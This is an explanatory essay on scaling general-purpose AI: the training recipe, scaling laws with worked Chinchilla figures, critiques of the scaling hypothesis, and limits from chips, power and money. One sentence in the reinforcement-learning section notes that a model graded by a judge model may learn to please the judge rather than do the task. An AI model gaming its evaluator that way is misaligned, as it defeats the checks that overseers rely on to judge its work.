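# Scaling AI from arbitrary data: which capabilities may arrive soon, and how much they would matter

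## What does it mean to scale from arbitrary data to a capable AI?

Scaling means getting a better AI system by training a bigger network on more data with more calculation. In an older approach, researchers wrote their own knowledge of chess, grammar or vision into a program built for that one purpose. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all rely on scaling. They start with text, code, images and recordings that people made for other purposes, train a network to predict this material, and then train it further until it is useful. The result can translate a letter, write a program and work through an exam, although nobody built a separate part for any of those tasks.

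Researchers call such systems general-purpose AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding idea, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ on whether the AI must match an ordinary worker or an expert, and on whether physical work counts. Readers can therefore learn little from a forecast of AGI until the forecaster says which definition they mean.

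### The recipe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make these systems. Each system is built on a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and training changes them slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the piece being processed.

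Developers start by collecting a huge number of examples from across the internet, few of which were made for training AI. They then clean the examples and convert them into a form that a neural network can process.

Pretraining then teaches the network to predict each successive piece of this data. After the words "the kettle began to", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the word that actually followed more probable. A pretraining run repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues whatever text it receives. If a user types in a question, the model may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

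Developers then turn the base model into something people can use, a stage they call post-training. Part of it is more imitation, this time of examples chosen to show the behaviour they want. The rest is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the score by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. A program can score millions of attempts that no person reads, so developers can scale up this kind of training much more easily than the kind that needs human judges.

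The last step takes place when someone uses the finished model. Developers now let models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then invented reasons why a white object fitted. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line and chose the coffee bean. Developers can also turn a model into an "agent" by connecting it to a web browser, a memory store and a computer, and adding software that lets it plan and act over many steps.

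Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (People in the industry also use "compute" to mean the chips or a chip's speed.) Training compute grows with the size of the network and the amount of data it processes, so it is a convenient single measure of scale.

For most of the past decade, more scale meant a larger training run, but since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. It is hard for outsiders to know how companies now divide their compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has said that companies use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's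 November 2025 interview* (2025) records that his source was "what people say on Twitter".

### How arbitrary are the data?

The data are arbitrary in the sense that nobody chose them for any one task. Pretraining can use them because it takes its targets from the data. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning, where people must select a target for every example, such as the label "cat" for a photograph. In a sequence, the next item serves as the target, so any long sequence can provide its own training examples and targets, whether it consists of English, computer code or sound. Developers have also applied deep learning to the structures of proteins and other molecules.

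In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the AI writer Gwern Branwen argues that people give off structured data as a by-product of living, much as microbes called cyanobacteria gave off the oxygen that filled the early atmosphere. He argues that logic, causality and history are implicit in what people write.

In other respects the data are far from arbitrary. Developers delete duplicates and harmful passages, remove some dangerous knowledge and private information, and adjust the balance between topics and sources. A growing share of post-training material is synthetic, meaning that algorithms or other models produced it. In distillation, a common method, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this successfully with as few as 1,000 examples. Because such material is made to teach models, "arbitrary" hardly describes post-training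 data, though it fits the bulk of pretraining data fairly well. Outsiders cannot say much more, since most developers disclose little about their training data.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, listed data quality and a broad distribution among the few things he thinks matter in training. An experiment with simple video games, which Gwern cites, shows why breadth matters. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Current systems also perform worse where data is sparse, such as in languages with little presence online.

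### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods able to use more and more computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

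Sutton's explanation is that the available computation is roughly constant within a single research project, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a result. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper and the built-in knowledge becomes an obstacle. He named two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. Amodei had written down a similar view a couple of years earlier, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the two hypotheses are basically the same.

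GPT-3 was the first striking test of the idea in language. OpenAI announced the model in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained only to predict the next piece of internet text. Training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost an estimated $5 million. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions. GPT-2 could already perform common language tasks, but GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. It did arithmetic, translation and anagrams this way.

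In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls that researchers were generally disappointed at first, because such a large model had brought only moderate gains on standard tests. He had expected the returns to fade at around 100 billion parameters, however, and when they did not, he took this in 2020 as evidence that much larger models would be worth their price.

Sutton does not accept language models as a clear example of his own lesson. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that the models use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, which his essay warned against. He expects systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions to overtake language models. When Patel suggested that a language model might be a good starting point for such learning, Sutton replied that one could always, in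 principle, begin with human knowledge and add the scalable method later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is relevant to this dispute because a model that attempts a proof and gets feedback on whether it works is learning from a consequence. Sutton grants that mathematics provides a real goal, but he denies that success there will carry over to the physical world, whose workings a system has to discover by acting in it. So far, combining the two kinds of training seems to have worked better than one would expect from his rule, at least in mathematics and code.

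### The weak and the strong hypothesis

People use "scaling hypothesis" for two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that a model's prediction error on data it was not trained on keeps falling predictably as scale increases. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that enough scaling will produce general intelligence. As Gwern puts it, once researchers have a network design that scales, ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge "as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data".

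The labels "weak" and "strong" are not quite standard. Gwern used "weak" for a view he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece and that each piece will then scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "strong" for the view that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. This version does not extend to general intelligence.

They object that only the weak hypothesis can be falsified. It would be false if error stopped falling as compute grew. The strong hypothesis does not specify which abilities will appear or at what scale, so no particular failure counts against it. They add that the weak hypothesis alone is of little interest, since people care about lower prediction error only for the abilities that may come with it.

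Gwern's essay supports them on the central point. He could calculate that a thousandfold increase in compute over GPT-3 should lower the error score from about 1.73 to about 1.24. But he said he did not know what a model with that score would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

But a vague hypothesis can still be tested through the sharper claims people derive from it. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay from the GPT-3 period, predicted that little would come of bigger models, although they would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning. That prediction has failed, since systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a gold-medal score. However, this does not show that pretraining alone is enough, because these were reasoning systems that relied heavily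 on the later steps of the recipe.

### Four questions that come apart

People arguing about scaling tend to conflate four questions: whether scaling will continue, which abilities it will produce, when those abilities will arrive, and what they would change. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Sutskever thinks that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what the models can do. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Someone who holds this view can expect data centres to keep growing and models' error to keep falling, and still doubt that this will lead to AGI. Error is also only loosely linked to ability. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that scaling laws describe the training task of predicting the next token (a word or part of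 a word), and don't directly predict performance on other tasks.

When a capability arrives depends on budgets, chips and new ideas as well as on what is possible in principle. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted the technology better than he predicted what people would do with it. He suggested that automated theorem proving was "perhaps" close to a sudden jump, and the Olympiad result came three years later. He also predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, but ChatGPT appeared within months and the companies rushed to compete with it. He has since called this his most important wrong prediction.

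Mathematicians would immediately notice a system that could prove hard theorems, but most employers might not, because most jobs do not consist of clearly stated problems with checkable answers. A bookkeeper or a site manager has to work out what the problem is, find missing documents, deal with colleagues and keep a project on course for weeks. The evidence up to the end of 2025 is consistent with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the Olympiad gold, and reports no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. In its assessment, agents could not yet carry out projects of several days on their own.

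A system could instead be mediocre at most work but good at finding flaws in software. An assistant that fails nine times in ten is useless to an accountant, who would have to check everything it did. But an attacker can run it a thousand times and ignore every attempt except one that breaks in. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, while such systems still made basic errors in ordinary multi-step tasks. Defenders can run the same search and repair the flaws it finds, and it remains uncertain which side gains more.

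## Why does learning to predict data produce general abilities?

During pretraining, a network gets a score for every token it predicts. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p. Suppose the text reads "the kettle began to boil". A network that gave "boil" a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of 4.6. Researchers call the average error over many tokens the cross-entropy, or the loss. Overconfidence doesn't lower the loss, because a confident wrong guess produces a very large error. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

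A network would have to know a great deal to predict data really well. That is most of the reason a task that sounds so narrow can produce a system that can translate or do algebra.

### Prediction and compression

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory ties prediction to file compression. With an ideal code, the number of bits a message takes is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gave it (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, 2024). A token with probability one half takes one bit, and a token with probability one in a hundred takes about 6.6. The average code length is the cross-entropy in different units, so training a network to predict text also trains a compressor. People connected compression with intelligence well before modern language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea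 from Shannon to the Hutter Prize, a Wikipedia compression contest that began in 2006.

A compressor can only shrink a file by finding regularities in it. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, was under a similar constraint. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or very roughly 5.6 trillion characters, and its 70 billion weights fit into about 140 gigabytes, a fortieth of the space the text takes up. It had no room to memorise most of the text, so it did better by storing whatever helped it predict many different pages. Some of what such models learn has little to do with language. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that language models could compete with standard compressors on images and audio, even though they hadn't been trained on either.

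A network needs different abilities to predict different pieces of text. To put "are" rather than "is" after "the keys to the old cabinet", it has to keep track of the subject. To complete "Ouagadougou is the capital of", it needs to have stored the name of the country. Few web pages contain the sum "4,718 + 2,956", so memorization helps little and the network needs something that works like addition. When a character in a novel finds letters missing from a drawer, what she says depends on who she thinks took them. People reason, plan and sometimes lie when they write, so a network that can model their thinking will predict their words better.

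That argument identifies abilities that would lower the loss, but training may not produce them. A network can instead learn a shortcut, such as imitating the style of a proof without its logic. Much of the possible reduction in loss also comes from learning things nobody wants, like the verbal habits of particular internet forums. Networks tend to learn common patterns first because those patterns affect more tokens. Advanced mathematics is rare on the open web, which is one reason developers now add more of it to the training data.

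### What meaningless data can teach

Researchers can test the argument more cleanly by training models on data that contains patterns but no facts. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of brackets before showing them any English. In the most useful version, every bracket that opened had to close, but pairs could cross, as in "([)]". A model with a billion parameters then reached the same loss on ordinary text as one trained without brackets, using 33% fewer tokens in total. The attention components it developed on brackets remained important for its grammar, which suggests that keeping track of open brackets is quite like keeping track of an unfinished clause.

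The benefit depends on the kind of pattern. Training on random strings made Hu and colleagues' models worse at English, and so did training too long on brackets. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested whether small networks could recall an item's partner from among 30 pairs. Training the networks on nested brackets beforehand raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the training sequences, keeping the symbols but destroying their order, the gain disappeared.

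Other groups have trained models on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed local rule. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) compared automata of different complexity. Models trained on complex automata later did better at reasoning tasks and at predicting chess moves than models trained on uniform or repetitive ones, and training on highly chaotic automata often gave poor results too. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), every sequence followed its own randomly generated rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. Training first on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language prediction by up to 6%, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. This helped more than training first on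 1.6 billion tokens of real text. The gain on school mathematics problems was small, from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts allowed.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains why training on randomly generated data can help a model predict data it has not seen. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights. Computation cannot add information to a random string, but it can add structure. A monkey at a typewriter has to hit every letter of Shakespeare by luck, while a monkey at a computer only has to hit on a program that prints Shakespeare, which is much shorter. A model trained only on the networks' output predicted six simple datasets better than chance without having seen them. Larger models did better, though a simple method that counts which characters follow which still beat them on some datasets. *Self-Play Pretraining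 with Zero Data* (2026) reports a similar result with programs that one network proposes and another learns from. Loss on natural data fell predictably as compute grew.

Bloem argues that the data people care about come from processes that a computer could simulate, and that such data share patterns. A general learner would then only need to be good at the kinds of structure that turn up in practice, so it would not be ruled out by the well-known theorem that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible tasks.

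These experiments are small, and *Logic Before Language* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind often used relatively small training runs. A network also can't learn facts such as the capital of Burkina Faso from cellular automata. But the experiments suggest that part of a model's generality comes from reusable procedures, such as retrieving something from earlier in a sequence or following a nested structure, which a network can learn from almost any data that require them.

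### The scaling law, with a worked example

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what another person will write. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

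Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Its size penalty is 0.083 and its data penalty is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so splitting a tenfold increase equally multiplies both N and D by about 3.16. This lowers the size penalty to 0.056, the data penalty to 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86.

For ten times the money, the larger run eliminates 29% of the removable loss. The gain looks small as a change in probability, because the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct token rises only from 14.4% to 15.5%, but even a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%.

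The formula also shows why the balance between size and data matters. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a higher loss for Gopher, about 1.99, and Chinchilla did beat it on a wide range of tests. OpenAI researchers had earlier recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to increase size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor.

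For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest where a small percentage increase in either N or D would reduce it by the same amount, which is where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. With the published fit, the two sides for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.046, so the formula implies that DeepMind should have used a smaller model and more data, even though it had chosen Chinchilla's proportions to be optimal.

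Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to a fitting program that stopped too early and to exponents that the 2022 paper rounded enough to spoil the fit. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With their unrounded values, the two sides become 0.028 and 0.027, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's. The results in the worked example change from 1.94 and 1.86 to 1.97 and 1.92. The 2022 numbers are best treated as a historical illustration.

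*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 ratio, often quoted as a general rule for training, only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may well prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other scaling curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard method returns. When extended to 300 times the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Careless fitting explains some of this spread, but in an artificial example two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. So there is very good evidence that loss falls with scale, but only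 weak evidence about how fast it will fall far beyond existing runs.

### Why a falling loss does not identify the next skill

Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to nearly 100%, its average loss falls by about 0.00005. In the example above, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.07, more than a thousand times as much. A model could therefore learn arithmetic without visibly changing the loss curve. When the loss does fall visibly, most of the improvement could come from predicting surnames better.

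Models with the same loss can also have different skills. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on a simulated stack, where the last item in is the first item out. These models predicted English no better than models that skipped this step, but they scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require a chain of facts after both groups had the same task training. Starting with a queue, where the first item in is the first out, produced a similar loss but not the higher scores.

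In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities as "emergent", meaning that larger models had them, small models lacked them, and the small models' results gave no sign that they would appear. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how the task is scored. Suppose a task asks for a five-digit answer and counts it only if every digit is right. Steady improvement on each digit then produces a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, while one that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores 33%, and at 95% the score is 77%.

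I don't think this proves that new abilities are predictable. An accountant has no use for a number with only four correct digits, so for her the jump in ability is real. Researchers also have to find a measure that improves smoothly before they can use it to forecast.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to predict performance without training new models. The researchers collected benchmark results for 77 public models from 21 families. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Supposedly emergent skills improved along a smooth S-shaped curve as these factors increased, and the researchers could predict them from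 models weaker than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also predicted how well GPT-4 would do at agent tasks.

This goes well beyond what Gwern could forecast from the loss alone in 2020, but curves of this kind can only be used to forecast skills that somebody has already written a test for.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

A model trained only on prediction learns to continue a text as people would, including people who get the answer wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead trains it to produce answers that pass a check. In a common version, the model might attempt a problem sixteen times. If a checking program accepts three attempts, training makes those three more likely and the others less likely. If all sixteen fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already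 succeeds sometimes, and pretraining provides one.

Reinforcement learning gives a model much less feedback per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, whereas a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens and then be told only whether its answer is right, which is at most one bit of information. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model can discover solutions that no person has written down.

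Much of the improvement comes from longer chains of thought. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that has to answer immediately can do little calculation on a hard problem. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation and keep partial results. Reinforcement learning makes long chains more useful, because attempts in which the model checks its work and backtracks from mistakes succeed more often.

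When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Roughly a hundred times more compute at run time raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain for the same increase in compute, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders have to infer these factors from the spacing. A chart for o1's successor, o3, fits the same pattern, with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

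Companies could afford this at first because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal spending on the two in July 2025.

These slopes suggest a very pessimistic forecast, but it relies on multiplying several rough estimates and assumes that methods stay as inefficient as they were for o1 and o3. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has estimated that a thousandfold increase in run-time compute improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, which was roughly the increase from each numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. If so, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold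 to deliver one more such improvement, which nobody could afford. Models kept improving through 2026, although the companies publish too little to show how much of this came from reinforcement learning.

Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied reinforcement learning methods directly in 2025, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time, and found that scores rise along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. With a stable method, they could predict the result of a long run from its early part. But no public formula for reinforcement learning is yet as widely accepted as the one for pretraining.

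Reinforcement learning depends on automatic checking, so it helps most on well-specified tasks. No program can check a marketing plan, because the results take months to arrive and have many causes. Developers can train a second model to act as judge, but the first may then learn to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the task. Extra thinking at run time has a similar limit, since generating a hundred answers helps little if nobody can tell which one is right.

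### The case that scaling will not reach general intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2024 that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They pointed out, as others had, that no law guarantees new abilities as the loss falls, and added that a trend line doesn't show when it will end. Processor clock speeds and airliner speeds rose for decades and then stopped, largely because going faster was no longer worthwhile. They also leaned towards thinking that language models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, in which case more data eventually stops helping.

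Part of their evidence is now out of date. They noted that models did poorly on benchmarks of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. The organisation behind ARC-AGI, the best-known series of such tests, has since verified scores of about 98% on the first version. They also thought that scaling might already be finished. But they said that training in which a system generates its own practice might work for code but would remain the exception in open-ended work, and this still looks about right.

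Their central argument about extrapolation still holds, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's results strengthen it. But if nobody can say where the trend ends, it's hard to see how anyone could be so sure it ends before AGI. The word "alone" also makes the claim difficult to test, because no leading developer now relies on pretraining alone.

A great deal of physical common sense is apparently implicit in text. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that predicting words doesn't give a system a model of the world. In a 2022 interview, he described an object on a table that moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explains this, so even a vastly larger GPT would never learn it. Later language models answer questions about such situations correctly.

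He has also argued that errors must accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of going irreparably wrong, a model gets through 1,000 tokens without such an error 37% of the time, and through 10,000 tokens almost never. But reasoning models write chains of that length and still solve Olympiad problems, and they often notice a mistake and go back. So the assumption that errors are irreparable must be wrong, at least in mathematics.

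LeCun's broader point about the physical world holds up better. Text comes in discrete tokens, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next one. Video doesn't, and a system that tries to predict every pixel faces far too many possible futures, most of them differing in details that don't matter. LeCun wants systems that predict a more abstract description of what will happen. The automata experiments of Lee and colleagues show that a predictor can infer the rules of a very small world, a 12-by-12 grid, but even a kitchen is far more complex than that.

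The psychologist Gary Marcus has focused on reliability. A model trained on prediction tends to produce text that is likely given what came before, and when it has seen a fact once or never, a fluent invention can be as likely as the truth. Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall" was wrong as a forecast of capabilities, but his complaint about reliability has held up better. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot repair mistakes, will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. When Sutskever was asked in 2023 what would most likely explain language models proving economically disappointing, he also named reliability. Checkable tasks partly avoid the problem, because a model can run the tests and try again. For other work, somebody still has to read the output, which can use up much of the time saved.

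The gap in data efficiency seems to me the strongest objection. According to Hu and colleagues, language models need 100,000 to a million times more data than people to reach human-level performance. Comparing word counts is a little unfair, because children also see, touch and experiment, and evolution has given them a head start. But the known shortcuts are far too small to close this gap. Training on brackets first saves a third of the tokens, and in the best case reported by Jiang and colleagues, a model needed 55% of the usual data.

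The gap hardly matters for many purposes, because a developer pays for the data once and can then run as many copies of the model as its computers allow. It does matter when the data don't exist, as with the unwritten habits of a particular firm or a scientific field that began last month. A new employee learns these from a few examples and remembers them. The weights of today's models normally stay fixed after training, so a model must rely on the notes and examples that fit into its input. Longer inputs and better notes may be an adequate substitute, but we can't predict whether they will be from scaling laws for pretraining loss.

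## Can compute, data, power and money keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 in 2020. Companies have published too little about their 2026 models for outsiders to check whether the trend has held.

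Developers achieved this growth by running more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). There is little room left to train for longer. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that, a company would do better to start later, because newer chips and better methods would let the later run overtake the earlier one. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

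Growth in training compute has paused before, when GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to OpenAI having too few chips, though headlines at the time declared scaling dead. A model with a hundred times GPT-4's pretraining compute would have needed about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months, and OpenAI had roughly 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, many of them already used to serve users. In the meantime, reinforcement learning offered gains for less compute.

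Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 fit this account. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well each base model predicts the company's internal code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce new mathematics. These losses are in natural-log units, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply.

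Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's help with the research. However, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the loss by itself, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Pachocki also gives no compute figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from bigger runs.

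### Chips and electricity

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI finds that the chips sold each quarter now provide about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, down from about six times in 2023. The total computing power of the world's installed AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, but it can't keep tripling if the amount added each year grows only 2.5-fold.

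The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about four times as many as a year before. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. If the two companies started with a 20% share and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

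In 2025, AI chip factories were short of memory and packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, rather than processors, according to Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Our latest work*. Memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to the same list. Manufacturers are adding capacity, and TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on it in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. A company short of chips has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model.

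Better chips and software make that choice somewhat easier. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use. The power needed for the largest training runs more than doubles each year and is on course to reach several gigawatts by 2030. Even so, Epoch AI considers power less of a bottleneck than most people think. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a gigawatt data centre, so a developer can pay well above the usual price for electricity without raising the total much. Developers could also split a training run between distant sites.

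Construction time is harder to get around. xAI brought 100,000 H100s online in four months, but a gigawatt site takes about two years. A company that orders one now for training in late 2028 must commit before it knows whether its 2027 models will be profitable. It may also have trouble getting permission to build. The National's *Nvidia sell-off resumes day after historic rally* (2026) reports that many of the Democrats who take control of Congress in January promised to push back against data centres.

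### Who pays

The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these increases mean that the amount of computing power added each year is about 2.5 times the amount added the year before (1.7 × 1.49). Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

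To get four times as much new compute each year, companies would have to multiply their annual spending by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, every year. If they spent $1 trillion in 2027, they would need $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is about a sixth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

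The case for continued investment rests on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI repeats a report that it was approaching $45 billion by May, but such a report is weaker evidence than audited accounts, and any annualised figure assumes that a short recent period will last all year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Customers were also competing for chips, and the price of renting one rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, which suggests that chips were not in oversupply.

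The doubts are about how companies will fund the next trillion dollars of spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five of the largest cloud companies were on track in June 2026 to be spending more on equipment and buildings by the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies have to cover that shortfall by using savings, borrowing or selling shares, so the build-out increasingly depends on investors and interest rates.

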